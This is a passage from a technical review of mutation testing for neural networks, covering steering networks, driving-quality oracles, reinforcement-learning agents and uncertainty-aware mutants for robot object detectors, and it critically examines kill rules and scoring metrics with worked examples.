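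The effect size matters because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant with enough training runs. If a mutant were 0.1 points worse than the original and the tester trained each 2,000 times, the p-value would fall just below 0.05, but $d$ would be only 0.06. Too few runs can hide a real difference, so Jahangirova and Tonella require enough for a statistical power above 0.95, which means that the test would detect a real effect more than 95% of the time.

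The study used 20 or 25 runs for each setting of each mutation operator, producing 16,300 retrained mutants and 7,460 mutants made by altering already trained networks. Of the 20 operators, 17 could produce mutants that some test sets killed and others missed. Duplicating data, shuffling data and changing biases never produced a killable mutant.

Fixed thresholds gave erratic results. On one digit classifier, the statistical rule killed mutants once 75% of the images of one digit were missing. A rule that required accuracy to drop by one point killed none until 99% were missing, and then only in 21 of 25 runs. On another classifier, the one-point rule killed some mutants with so few wrong labels that they showed no effect under the statistical rule.

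The threshold rule was useless for the steering network. It counted a mutant as killed if the predicted angle was off by more than 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5 on at least one image, and every mutant was killed at all three thresholds. The original network would have failed too, at least at the two lower thresholds, because its mean squared error was 0.21, which means it was off by more than 0.45 on at least one image.

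The statistical rule also has a weakness on steering networks. Jahangirova and Tonella compare the angles predicted by the original and the mutant without measuring how far each is from the correct angle. Comparing averages could therefore miss a mutant that steers too far left on some images and too far right by the same amount on others.

A surviving mutant is also less informative than in ordinary code, where the altered line suggests what test to add. Jahangirova and Tonella point out that an engineer who knows the tests didn't detect the removal of an activation function still doesn't know which images are missing from the test set.

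### DeepCrime on a steering network

Humbatova and colleagues kept the statistical rule but raised the minimum effect size to 0.5, and trained every original and mutant 20 times. This took 13,400 trainings across five networks. One was a steering network with 9,792 training images and 2,432 test images.

Of the fifteen operators applicable to the steering network, seven produced killable mutants. Faults in the labels, the amount of data and the length of training were detectable over most of their range. The other eight operators had no detectable effect at any setting tested. They included changing an activation function and removing the validation data, which developers use to monitor training. The weakest detectable labelling fault altered 18.75% of the labels in one group of angles. Jahangirova and Tonella had found a similar limit, between 10% and 25%.

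DeepCrime estimates which mutants are killable by using the training images as a reference, on the reasoning that a network is most sensitive to the data it learned from. In an example from the paper, the training images can detect the loss of 5% or more of the data, and the test images can detect the loss of 25% or more. The score for that operator is the ratio of the two ranges up to 99%:

$$\frac{0.99 - 0.25}{0.99 - 0.05} = \frac{0.74}{0.94} \approx 0.79$$

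The overall score is the average over all operators. The full test set of the steering network scored 0.77.

A useful score should fall when the test set gets worse. Humbatova and colleagues checked for this by building a weak set of 1,000 images. DeepCrime's score fell from 0.77 to 0, while DeepMutation++'s fell only from 0.198 to 0.191. They conclude that DeepCrime is far better at distinguishing strong tests from weak ones.

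However, the comparison is biased in DeepCrime's favour. The weak set consisted of the images on which the error varied most from one training to the next. Cohen's d divides by this kind of variation, so these images are likely to push it below 0.5 whatever the fault. DeepMutation++ scores each image separately and does not divide by the variation. The experiment therefore changes both the operators and the scoring rule, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from basing operators on real faults. Mutating a network after training also introduces randomness, because a tool may pick different neurons or layers each time. *MuFF* (2025) names this as a cause of unstable scores.

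### Recorded images and driving in a loop

Both studies tested steering networks offline, meaning on a fixed set of recorded images. In online testing, the network drives a car in a simulator, and each steering angle affects the next camera image.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the results can differ. Let $x_t$ be the car's distance from the centre of the lane at step $t$, and suppose that

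$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + e$$

Here $e$ is the sideways error that the network adds at each step, and $a$ describes how it reacts when the car is already off centre. If $a$ is 0.5, the network corrects half the distance at every step. If $a$ is 1, it doesn't react at all, and if $a$ is above 1, it makes matters worse. With $e$ at 0.1 m and a car that starts in the centre, the distances are:

| Network's reaction | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
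|---|---|---|
| Corrects half ($a = 0.5$) | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Doesn't react ($a = 1$) | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Makes it worse ($a = 1.1$) | 1.6 m | 5.7 m |

The three networks may look identical in offline tests. If the recorded drives stayed near the centre of the lane, $x_t$ is close to zero in every image, and each network shows the same 0.1 m error. Their errors differ only when the car is farther from the centre than it was in the recordings.

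Offline testing can also make a network look worse than it is. Suppose the network with $a = 0.5$ misreads a single image and moves the car 0.4 m to one side, but makes no other errors. The distance then shrinks to 0.2 m, 0.1 m and 0.05 m. A test on recorded images would show a large error, yet the car would hardly leave its line.

Codevilla and colleagues (2018) studied how a network's errors on recorded images relate to its driving quality in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-Based Driving Models*. Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021) report in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* that the study found that the two do not necessarily correlate, and that two networks with similar errors may drive very differently. Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020) also compared offline and online testing in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. Jahangirova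 and colleagues object that both studies measured driving quality only coarsely.

Offline testing remains useful because it takes few resources and works with photographs of real roads. The results of online tests depend on how realistic the simulator is. Metamorphic tests compare the steering angle before and after a change to an image. When they run on recorded images, they have the same limits as offline testing.

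### Driving quality as an oracle

An online test needs an oracle for the drive as a whole. The usual oracle checks only whether the car collides with something or leaves the road, so it passes a car that swerves from side to side within its lane. Jahangirova and colleagues looked for finer measures in research on human drivers, such as studies of tired or distracted drivers. They extracted 126 metrics from 281 papers, including the average distance from the lane centre, the variation in speed and the number of sharp steering corrections.

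Jahangirova and colleagues could use 26 of these metrics in the Udacity simulator, which has no other vehicles, pedestrians or traffic signs. To find out which match human judgement, they recorded DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia, and mutants of it driving on three tracks. They cut the recordings into clips of 10 to 15 seconds, and 63 people with driving licences rated the clips from 1 (very low quality) to 5 (excellent). On average, five people rated each clip. The raters' agreement was only fair by the usual standard, and the researchers dropped two of the twelve questionnaires because agreement on them was even lower.

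The car's average distance from the lane centre correlated most strongly with the ratings, at −0.64 over the 96 remaining clips, with people giving lower ratings when the car strayed further. Over all tracks, 13 of the 26 metrics correlated significantly with the ratings, and 25 did so on at least one track.

The figure of 25 is less impressive given that 26 metrics on three tracks make 78 tests, about four of which would come out significant by chance alone. Some metrics also related to the ratings differently on different roads. A larger average steering angle went with poor ratings on the gentle lakeside track (−0.55) and with good ratings on the narrow jungle track (+0.47), so a threshold set on one road could be wrong on another.

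### Thresholds and false alarms

To turn the metrics into an oracle, Jahangirova and colleagues divide the track into sectors. A car passes a sector $x$ if every metric $m_i$ stays within its threshold $t_i$:

$$O(x) = \big(m_1(x) \le t_1\big) \land \dots \land \big(m_n(x) \le t_n\big)$$

If each threshold equals the worst value that the original car produced, the original never triggers an alarm, but one bad sector can make the threshold too lenient. In an invented example, the original strays at most 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.2 m from the centre in four sectors. A threshold of 1.2 m misses a mutant that strays 0.6 to 0.9 m everywhere. If the tester accepts a false alarm in the last sector, the threshold can drop to 0.5 m, and the mutant triggers an alarm in all four sectors. Jahangirova and colleagues used a constraint solver to choose the sectors in which to accept false alarms so that the oracle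 detected as many faulty drives as possible.

Jahangirova and colleagues made 50 mutants of DAVE-2 and 50 of Chauffeur, another steering network, on the lakeside track. For each network, 24 mutants came from DeepMutation++ and 26 from DeepCrime. Of the 100, 39 crashed or crossed a line. A plain safety property would kill these, so they were excluded, leaving 28 mutants of DAVE-2 and 33 of Chauffeur. The researchers set the thresholds using DAVE-2 and its mutants, then tested those thresholds on Chauffeur. An alarm in any one sector was enough to kill a mutant.

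| Metrics in the oracle | False alarms accepted on DAVE-2 | False alarms on Chauffeur | Chauffeur mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2/33 (6%) |
| 2 | 11% | 7% | 33/33 (100%) |
| 5 | 7% | 0% | 21/33 (64%) |
| 7 | 0% | 39% | 33/33 (100%) |
| 7 | 4% | 0% | 24/33 (73%) |
| 7 | 11% | 7% | 33/33 (100%) |

Jahangirova and colleagues summarise the best results as a detection rate of 73% to 100% with false alarms between 0% and 7%. The detection rate is a share of mutants, but the false-alarm rate is a share of sectors, and the percentages imply that there were 28 sectors. A false-alarm rate of 7% means that the original Chauffeur set off the alarm in two of them. Since an alarm in one sector is enough to kill a mutant, the same oracle would have killed the original as well. This is true of every oracle in the study that killed all 33 mutants. Among the oracles that would not have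 killed the original, the best killed 24 of the 33 mutants.

Even that result may not carry over to a third network. The seven-metric oracle that raised no false alarms on DAVE-2 raised them in 39% of the sectors on Chauffeur, and allowing a single false alarm on DAVE-2 reduced this to zero. Jahangirova and colleagues chose the best combinations after seeing the Chauffeur results, and had no other network to confirm them on.

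Human judgement also has less influence on these oracles than the design suggests. The ratings were used to exclude metrics that matched them on no track, and only the maximum speed was excluded. The remaining metrics were added to the oracle in an order that depended on how much of the variation between clips each one explained. The average distance from the lane centre matched the ratings best, but it came 22nd of 23 and appears in none of the oracles in the table. The maximum distance, which is closely related, came second. Variation in speed came fourth, although its correlation with the ratings over all tracks was −0.03.

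Jahangirova presented these metrics as "human-aligned" in a 2025 keynote talk, *Oracle Generation for Autonomous Driving*. The abstract describes the same steps as the 2021 study, from the literature survey to the oracles, and adds no measurements.

The 2021 study describes no repeated trainings, so some of the mutants from DeepCrime may drive differently from the original only because training is random. A tester could address this with statistical killing by training the original and the mutant 20 times each, letting all 40 networks drive, and comparing the two sets of driving metrics. This would require 20 trainings per mutant, as in DeepCrime, plus a simulated drive for each network.

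## Seeded faults in controllers trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the program that controls the machine, called the agent, learns by trying actions in a simulator and receiving a numerical reward after each one. It needs no recordings, unlike a steering network, which learns from recordings of earlier drives. In CartPole, a standard exercise, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole that stands on a pivot on the cart. It earns a point for every step until the pole tips too far, the cart leaves its track or 500 steps have passed. Each such run is called an episode.

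The agent's policy, the rule that turns the current situation into an action, is a neural network in all the experiments below. Its first actions are close to random. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to maximise the return, a sum of future rewards in which distant ones count for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

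The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a delay of 50 steps reduces the value of a point to about 0.6. At 0.9, the same delay reduces it to about 0.005, so training gives almost no weight to whether the cart is drifting slowly towards the end of its track.

Reinforcement learning doesn't use a recorded correct action for each situation, so researchers can't seed faults by corrupting labels or compare accuracy to decide when a test kills a mutant. They had to find new faults to seed and new criteria for killing mutants.

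### A test is a starting configuration

The controller's actions affect its later inputs, so a fixed series of inputs cannot serve as a test. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a test as an initial state or a configuration of the environment from which the agent acts on its own. On CartPole, a test might place the cart slightly left of centre with the pole leaning two degrees to the right. Tests for the paper's larger tasks take more numbers to specify: 15 for a two-legged robot on rough ground, and 66 for a car in the driving simulator CARLA, including its route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles.

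Some configurations are impossible for any agent, such as a car starting one metre from a wall at full speed. Kang and colleagues therefore count a failure only if a second, independently trained agent completes the same task. This check is cautious because it also discards difficult configurations that both agents fail but a better one could handle.

### The first kill rule and its problems

Lu, Sun and Sun (2022) proposed operators for reinforcement learning in *Towards Mutation Testing of Reinforcement Learning Systems*, with test environments in place of ordinary test cases. They let the original and the mutant each run for several episodes and compare the average rewards. The mutant counts as killed if

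$$\frac{\bar{r}_{\text{mutant}}}{\bar{r}_{\text{original}}} < 0.8$$

*Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) objects that the rule compares only one pair of agents, so the result depends on chance in training, as it does with steering networks. The rule also fails when rewards are negative. If the original averages −50 and the mutant −100, the ratio is 2, and the mutant survives even though it performs worse.

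Tambon and colleagues also criticise the mutation operators. Some change epsilon, the probability that an agent tries a random action during training, but only certain algorithms use epsilon. Adding or removing a neuron in one layer will probably crash the program, because that layer's output no longer matches the next layer's input size. They found no real fault that would justify some other operators, such as one that shuffles the priorities by which an agent chooses past experiences to learn from.

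### Eleven operators and three kill rules

The RLMutation framework has 11 operators, based on those of Lu and colleagues and on faults from existing taxonomies and from tools for other neural networks. One of these taxonomies, by Nikanjam and colleagues (2022), covers bugs in reinforcement-learning programs and shows that many occur because developers implement the method's concepts incorrectly.

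| Where the fault acts | What the operators do |
|---|---|
| Environment | Add noise to the reward; return a state and reward that don't belong together; return a matching pair from an unrelated moment; repeat the previous observation |
| Agent | Leave out the discount factor; add up rewards in the wrong order; never update the observed state; omit the end of the episode; use a wrong loss function |
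| Policy network | Change the activation function; change the optimiser, the method that adjusts the weights |

All these faults act during training. In the experiment, the environment faults affected every step. A faulty reward sensor, for example, may lead the agent to learn a poor policy. The tester then looks for signs of that policy in an environment where the sensor works.

Tambon and colleagues tried the operators on CartPole and on LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land between two flags, using three training algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN. For each combination of task, algorithm and fault, they trained 20 agents with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Even without mutations, chance alone can make agents' scores vary widely. On CartPole, all 20 unmutated PPO agents and all 20 unmutated A2C agents reached the maximum of 500 points, but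 the unmutated DQN agents averaged 414 with a standard deviation of 143.

They then compared three kill rules. The first extends Lu's ratio to 20 pairs of agents and counts a mutant as killed if the ratio is below 0.9 for at least 80% of the pairs. The second applies DeepCrime's statistical rule to rewards instead of accuracies.

The third asks whether mutants differ from originals by more than originals differ from one another. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and has a maximum of 1. The tester repeatedly draws ten of the 20 originals and measures how far their rewards are from those of other originals, then does the same between originals and mutants. If the distances to the mutants are significantly larger, the mutant is killed. The published results, for the environment in which the agents trained, give these totals:

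| Task and algorithm | Mutants | Killed by ratios | Killed by rewards | Killed by distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, PPO | 12 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| CartPole, A2C | 12 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| CartPole, DQN | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 12 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 12 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 68 | 44 (65%) | 49 (72%) | 57 (84%) |

The agents and the environment are the same in all three columns, so changing the kill rule alone raises the score from 65% to 84%. Tambon and colleagues treat the additional kills as an improvement. Some of them may be, because the ratio rule missed reward noise on CartPole with A2C, where the difference in rewards was significant but only a quarter of the pairs fell below the threshold.

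A rule that kills more mutants isn't necessarily more accurate, though. On CartPole with PPO, the distance rule killed the mutant that omits the end of the episode, although only one of the 20 pairs had a ratio below 0.9. All the originals scored 500, so the distance between any two groups of them was zero, and even a few weaker agents among the mutants would stand out. The repeated draws also come from the same 20 agents and overlap heavily, which can make a statistical test overstate the significance of a difference. Comparing two separate sets of originals would measure each rule's false positive rate.

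### Trivial and combined faults

To get more tests, Tambon and colleagues changed the physics of each task instead of the starting position. They varied the masses of the cart and the pole on CartPole, and gravity and the power of the side engines on LunarLander. Environments too close to the original add little, and every agent fails in extreme ones, so they used a binary search to find the largest change at which the original agents' rewards still did not differ significantly from their usual ones. This produced four test environments for each algorithm on CartPole and eight or nine on LunarLander when they used the reward rule.

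By that rule, every test environment killed the same six of the twelve mutants wherever they applied. These included the wrong loss function, the state that never updates and the changed optimiser. Agents with such faults learn so little that a developer would probably notice from the training rewards, before running any test. The other mutants were more informative. With PPO on LunarLander, four of eight environments killed a mutant with a changed activation function. All four had weaker gravity than the original, so a tester who only made gravity stronger would have missed the fault.

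Tambon and colleagues also trained agents with two faults at once, which they call higher-order mutants. They combined only faults that some of the test environments killed and others missed. Write $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the sets of environments that kill each fault on its own, and $T_H$ for the set that kills the combination. The combination is subsuming, meaning harder to detect than its parts, if

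$$|T_H| < |T_1 \cup T_2|$$

and strongly subsuming if $T_H$ lies entirely within $T_1 \cap T_2$. Suppose environments 1, 2 and 3 kill one fault, environments 2, 3 and 4 kill the other, and only environment 2 kills the combination, perhaps because the faults partly cancel out. A tester who keeps only environment 3 will detect each fault separately but miss them together.

Such cases matter for the coupling effect. Of 35 combinations, 22 were subsuming, two of them strongly. But in every case, at least one environment that killed the combination also killed one of its parts, so none of the combinations required an entirely new kind of test. These results are weak evidence for or against the effect because, with so few environments, one verdict that changes by chance can turn an ordinary combination into a subsuming one.

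### Faults mined for muPRL

In *µPRL*, Thomas and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy of reinforcement-learning faults by mining software repositories. They derived 15 mutation operators from the taxonomy and implemented eight in a tool, muPRL. The operators include changes to the discount factor, training length and replay settings.

The discount factor determines how much future rewards count during training. If a developer types 0.9 instead of 0.99, an agent on CartPole may learn to keep the pole up for the next few seconds while the cart drifts off its track. The program doesn't crash, and many episodes may still succeed.

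Shorter training gives the agent less time to encounter unusual situations. The agent may balance the pole from an upright start but fail from a steep angle because it has rarely practised that recovery.

In replay, algorithms such as DQN store past transitions in a buffer and learn from random samples of them. Each transition consists of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. If the buffer is too small, it holds only recent transitions. Once the agent balances the pole well, almost all of these show the pole nearly upright, and later updates can overwrite what the agent learned about recovering from a fall.

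All three faults leave the agent working some of the time, so a useful test has to find the starting configurations from which the agent fails.

### Fisher's test on successes and failures

muPRL trains the original ten times and each mutant ten times. Each mutant shares a random seed with one of the originals, which gives ten pairs. Both agents in a pair face the same kind of test, and muPRL counts how often each succeeds. This is closer to a safety requirement than the average reward is. If the reward for a spacecraft depends partly on fuel, a mutant that lands safely but burns more fuel has a lower reward without any more failures.

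The following invented results are for 50 episodes per agent:

| Agent | Successes | Failures | p-value against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 5 | |
| Mutant E | 38 | 12 | 0.11 |
| Mutant F | 30 | 20 | 0.001 |

Fisher's exact test gives the p-values. The original and mutant E have 17 failures in 100 episodes between them. If both agents were equally reliable, those 17 failures would be divided between them at random, and the probability that exactly $k$ belong to the original would be

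$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{50}{k}\binom{50}{17-k}}{\binom{100}{17}}$$

The p-value is the total probability of all divisions at least as uneven as 5 against 12, in either direction. It is 0.11, so the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. For mutant F, a division at least as uneven as 5 against 20 would occur about one time in a thousand.

In this example, the mutant needs at least nine more failures than the original to count as different. More episodes would reveal smaller differences. If the original and mutant E kept the same success rates over 200 episodes each, they would succeed 180 and 152 times, a clearly significant difference.

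A significant difference between two agents could be due to an unlucky training run, so muPRL counts a mutant as killed only if at least half of the eligible pairs differ significantly. If all ten pairs are eligible, at least five have to differ.

The half rule protects well against chance variation between episodes, but less well against differences between training runs. If the two agents in every pair were equally reliable, the probability of five or more significant results out of ten would be below 0.01%. But if two correct agents differed significantly in 30% of pairs because one had trained better, a harmless mutation would have about a 15% chance of counting as killed. Shared seeds reduce this risk by giving both agents the same start, but their experiences diverge as soon as the mutation changes one action.

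Before comparing test generators, muPRL removes trivial mutants, which almost any tests would kill, and mutants that are probably equivalent.

### How well the mutants separate strong tests from weak ones

Thomas and colleagues use two test generators to check that better tests get a higher score. The strong one uses a failure predictor, a model that learns from an agent's failures to estimate how likely a new starting configuration is to cause another. The weak one does not seek out failures. Their measure of sensitivity compares the two scores:

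$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{strong}} - \text{score}_{\text{weak}}}{\text{score}_{\text{strong}}}$$

If the strong tests score 0.8 and the weak ones 0.4, the sensitivity is 0.5. Equal scores give 0.

muPRL reached a sensitivity of 0.11 and 0.18 on CartPole. On three harder tasks, the values ranged from 0.50 to 1.00. These were LunarLander, Parking, in which a car has to reach a parking space, and Humanoid, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to walk. RLMutation reached at most 0.04.

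A low value is plausible on CartPole. Kang and colleagues found that random starts do well on simple tasks, often better than more elaborate generators, while guidance matters more on complex tasks. If almost any set of starts reveals the faults, the generators will score about the same even on a perfect measure.

The highest value is the least impressive. On Humanoid with the training algorithm SAC, the weak tests scored 0.00 and the strong ones 0.17, so the sensitivity was

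$$\frac{0.17 - 0.00}{0.17} = 1.00$$

The "strong" tests still missed most of the mutants. Sensitivity measures the relative gap between the two sets of tests, so it is 1.00 whenever the strong tests kill at least one mutant and the weak tests kill none. If the strong tests killed every mutant and the weak tests killed half, sensitivity would be only 0.50. A tester also needs the scores of both sets to know how many faults escape.

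Removing trivial mutants also raises the sensitivity. Suppose eight of ten mutants are trivial. Both generators kill those eight, and only the strong one kills the other two. The scores are 1.0 and 0.8, so the sensitivity is 0.20. Without the trivial mutants, the scores are 1.0 and 0, and the sensitivity is 1.00, although the tests and the remaining mutants are the same. Trivial mutants are worth removing because they don't help show which tests are better. But their effect on sensitivity means that muPRL's lead over RLMutation, half of whose mutants were killed by every environment, may not come from the realism of its faults. The tools also use different kill rules, so the comparison cannot isolate the value of mining real bugs.

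The strong generator's failure predictor is trained on the failures of each mutant, so it can look for weaknesses in the same agent it will test. Few testers would have this advantage, because someone preparing tests for an unknown fault has no failures of the faulty agent to learn from. The experiment therefore shows that muPRL's mutants can distinguish a generator that uses such failures from one that doesn't, but not that they would correctly rank two generators built without them.

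A fairer version would train the predictor only on the original's failures and then test the mutants. Kang and colleagues offer indirect support for this. They trained models to warn of crashes early, using crashes found by one generator, and the models were usually still more than 95% accurate on crashes found by another. The generators tested the same agent, however, so this result doesn't show that a correct agent's failures resemble a faulty one's.

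Good predictors would be valuable because random starts rarely make a well-trained agent fail. The two-legged robot in the study by Kang and colleagues failed from 1.6% of 1,000 random configurations, an average of less than one failure in 50 episodes. If the original agent has no failures in 50 episodes, the mutant must fail at least six times for the difference to be significant under Fisher's test. A fault that raised the failure rate fivefold, to 8%, would cause about four failures, so it would usually go undetected. To detect such a fault, a tester can run many more episodes or choose starts where failures are more common.

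Thomas and colleagues also used a bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on random resamples of the same data, to check how stable their results were. The results agreed 88% of the time, which is reasonable for ten trainings, but in about one case in eight a different sample could change the result. A bootstrap also cannot reproduce a rare training outcome that didn't occur among the original ten.

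### More operators and better test generators

In *DRLMutation*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) developed a broad set of mutation operators by systematically combining choices of which part of the system to alter, how to alter it and how to introduce the change. After filtering the combinations, they had 107 operators, some for the training process and others for the trained agent. They tried these on five tasks, including CartPole, LunarLander and driving in CARLA.

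Li and colleagues report that most of the operators can harm an agent's decisions without disturbing its training. Testers most need to worry about these faults, because the training rewards don't reveal them. Having many operators also allows finer distinctions between sets of tests, provided that the faults differ in severity. But a systematic list includes whatever can go wrong in principle, while muPRL's shorter list comes from faults that developers actually made. A score over all 107 operators could therefore give great weight to mistakes that developers rarely make.

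Kang and colleagues compared test generators by running five published methods and random testing under the same conditions on three tasks. MDPFuzz, which guides its search with a statistical model of the situations already seen, found the most crashes. SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it resembles previous ones, found more varied crashes. Retraining the agents on the crashes made them more robust with most of the methods, and the methods that sought variety helped most.

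These results suggest that a test generator should not be judged only by how many failures it finds. A hundred crashes from nearly the same starting conditions may expose a single weakness, and a mutation score can reflect this if the mutants fail in different situations. However, Kang and colleagues counted crashes in agents without seeded faults, so the generator that found the most crashes would not necessarily kill the most mutants.

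## Mutants that add uncertainty to robots' neural networks

*UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seeds a fault that changes from one run to the next, unlike the fixed fault in a DeepMutation mutant with a silenced neuron. Its mutants switch off random parts of a robot's neural network each time the network processes an image, which makes its predictions less certain. It then measures how well different sets of test images expose the resulting errors.

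One of their robots removes stickers from used laptops at the Danish Technological Institute (DTI). Its learned component is an object detector, a network that takes a photograph and returns a list of objects. Each object has a bounding box (a rectangle around it) and a probability for each possible label, such as sticker or manufacturer's logo. The robot leaves behind any sticker the detector misses, and it may damage the laptop's surface if the detector reports a sticker where there is none.

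### Estimating the uncertainty of a prediction

*Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Fumera and Roli, 2023) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. One is noise in the data, such as blur in a photograph. The other is limited knowledge of the right model, for instance because the training images contained no stickers of a certain kind. More training images help with unfamiliar stickers but not with blur.

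The detector's own probabilities are a poor guide to its uncertainty about unfamiliar objects, because a network can assign 99% to a wrong label. Monte Carlo dropout is another way to estimate uncertainty. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. In the Monte Carlo version, as *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains, dropout stays on after training, and the network processes the same image many times with different neurons switched off. The more its outputs vary, the higher the estimated uncertainty. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random weights, and its uncertainty estimate is based on how much their outputs differ.

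Lu, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software*, applied Monte Carlo dropout to DTI's sticker detectors, with 20 passes per image. They calculated five measures, which UAMTERS reuses:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Variation ratio | Share of passes whose label differs from the most common one |
| Shannon entropy | How evenly the average probabilities are spread over the labels |
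| Mutual information | Entropy of the average probabilities minus the average entropy of the single passes |
| Total variance | Sum of the variances of the box's four coordinates |
| Predictive surface | Average area over which the box's corners scatter |

If $\bar p_c$ is the average probability of label $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$$

Suppose every pass for one sticker gives 60% for "sticker" and 40% for "logo". For another sticker, 12 passes give 100% for "sticker" and 8 give 100% for "logo". The averages are the same, so both have an entropy of 0.67. But the first sticker has a variation ratio and mutual information of 0, while the second has a variation ratio of 0.4 and mutual information of 0.67, because only the second sticker's predictions depend on which neurons are missing.

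Each pass returns its own list of boxes, so a program has to group the boxes that belong to the same object. In the 2024 study, a group needed at least three boxes, and the uncertainty measures ignored passes in which the detector did not find the object. A sticker that the detector finds in only 3 of 20 passes, with the same label each time, therefore has a variation ratio of 0.

### Dropout as a seeded fault

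The first operator, MCD, adds Monte Carlo dropout to a trained network and leaves it on during testing. The operator's one parameter is the probability of switching off each neuron, and Lu and colleagues used nine values from 0.10 to 0.50.

The other operator, MCB, switches off square blocks of neighbouring cells in feature maps, the grids in which an image detector stores much of its information. Each cell corresponds to a region of the photograph. Neighbouring cells hold overlapping information, so a network can often make up for a single missing cell, but a missing block is harder to make up for. MCB's parameters are the drop probability and the block's width, which was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 cells. The five widths and nine probabilities give 45 mutants per network, and MCD's nine bring the total to 54. The nine MCB mutants with a block width of 1 drop single cells, so they should behave much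 like MCD mutants.

Both operators act on three late layers of each network and leave the trained weights unchanged. Each pass selects neurons or blocks at random, so the same mutant may detect a sticker in a photograph on one run and miss it on the next.

### Misses, ghosts and shifted boxes

Before scoring a set of tests, Lu and colleagues remove the images on which the original network fails. They then compare each mutant's detections with the original's. Two detections match if they have the same label and their boxes have an intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area covered, of more than 0.5. An object that only the original detects is a miss, and one that only the mutant detects is a ghost.

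Their baseline is a plain mutation score. They run each mutant repeatedly and count it as killed if, on at least one image, misses or ghosts occur in significantly more runs than expected by chance.

The new object-level scores measure how many detections change:

$$\text{miss score} = \frac{\text{misses}}{\text{misses} + \text{matches}}$$

$$\text{ghost score} = \frac{\text{ghosts}}{\text{misses} + \text{matches} + \text{ghosts}}$$

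$$\text{combined score} = \frac{\text{misses} + \text{ghosts}}{\text{misses} + \text{matches} + \text{ghosts}}$$

Suppose the original finds ten stickers in the test images, and a mutant finds eight of them and adds one ghost. The mutant's miss score is 2/10 (0.20), its ghost score is 1/11 (0.09), and its combined score is 3/11 (0.27). A mutant that finds nothing has a combined score of 1. If both mutants fail consistently, each counts as one kill in the plain score.

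Another score averages 1 − IoU over the matches, which captures boxes that have moved slightly. If a 10 cm square box shifts sideways by 2 cm, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, and the detections still match. If it shifts by 4 cm, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, and the single sticker counts as both a miss and a ghost.

The last group consists of the uncertainty-aware scores:

$$\text{uncertainty-aware score} = |U_{\text{original}} - U_{\text{mutant}}|$$

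where $U$ is one of the five measures of uncertainty. If the entropy of the matched stickers rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the score is 0.25. Lu and colleagues calculate it separately for matches, misses and ghosts, which gives 15 scores.

Lu and colleagues also plot the scores against the drop probability, but they merge the results of all the test suites for each network, so the plots show how the scores change as uncertainty increases but not how any one suite performs at each level. A single score per suite, covering all levels, can hide differences between suites. For example, if suite A scores 0.10 on weak mutants and 0.30 on strong ones, while suite B scores 0.00 and 0.40, both average 0.20, but only suite A exposes the weak faults.

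### Three robots

Besides the sticker robot, the experiments cover a DTI laptop-disassembly robot and TIAGo Pro, a mobile robot with an arm, made by the Spanish company PAL Robotics.

| Robot | Detector's task | Networks | Test suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker remover | Find stickers | Faster R-CNN (two versions), RetinaNet (two versions), SSD300 | 150 real photographs; 150 images from DALL-E 3; 150 from Stable Diffusion 3 |
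| Laptop disassembler | Find screws | YOLOv11 | 25 images in normal light; 125 under- or overexposed images |
| TIAGo Pro | Find faces | YuNet and a smaller version | 1,416 images with 1–3 faces; 309 with 4–9; 88 with 10 or more |

Lu and colleagues mention seven networks but report results for these eight, for a total of 432 mutants. They do not state how many times they ran each mutant. The face images come from WIDER FACE, a public collection, because PAL Robotics had no test suite of its own.

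The table gives the plain score and the combined object-level score, both counting misses and ghosts, with the test suites in the order above.

| Network | Plain score | Object-level score |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.010 / 0.028 / 0.043 |
| Faster R-CNN, version 2 | 0.91 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.005 / 0.041 / 0.067 |
| RetinaNet | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.015 / 0.021 / 0.027 |
| RetinaNet, version 2 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.007 / 0.011 / 0.035 |
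| SSD300 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.635 / 0.500 / 0.515 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.20 / 1.00 | 0.000 / 0.008 |
| YuNet | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.662 / 0.496 / 0.327 |
| YuNet, smaller version | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.708 / 0.507 / 0.336 |

On six of the eight networks, every test suite killed all 54 mutants by the plain rule. The object-level score showed statistically significant differences between the suites on all eight. Lu and colleagues conclude that their scores better distinguish the quality of test suites.

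### Whether a higher score means better tests

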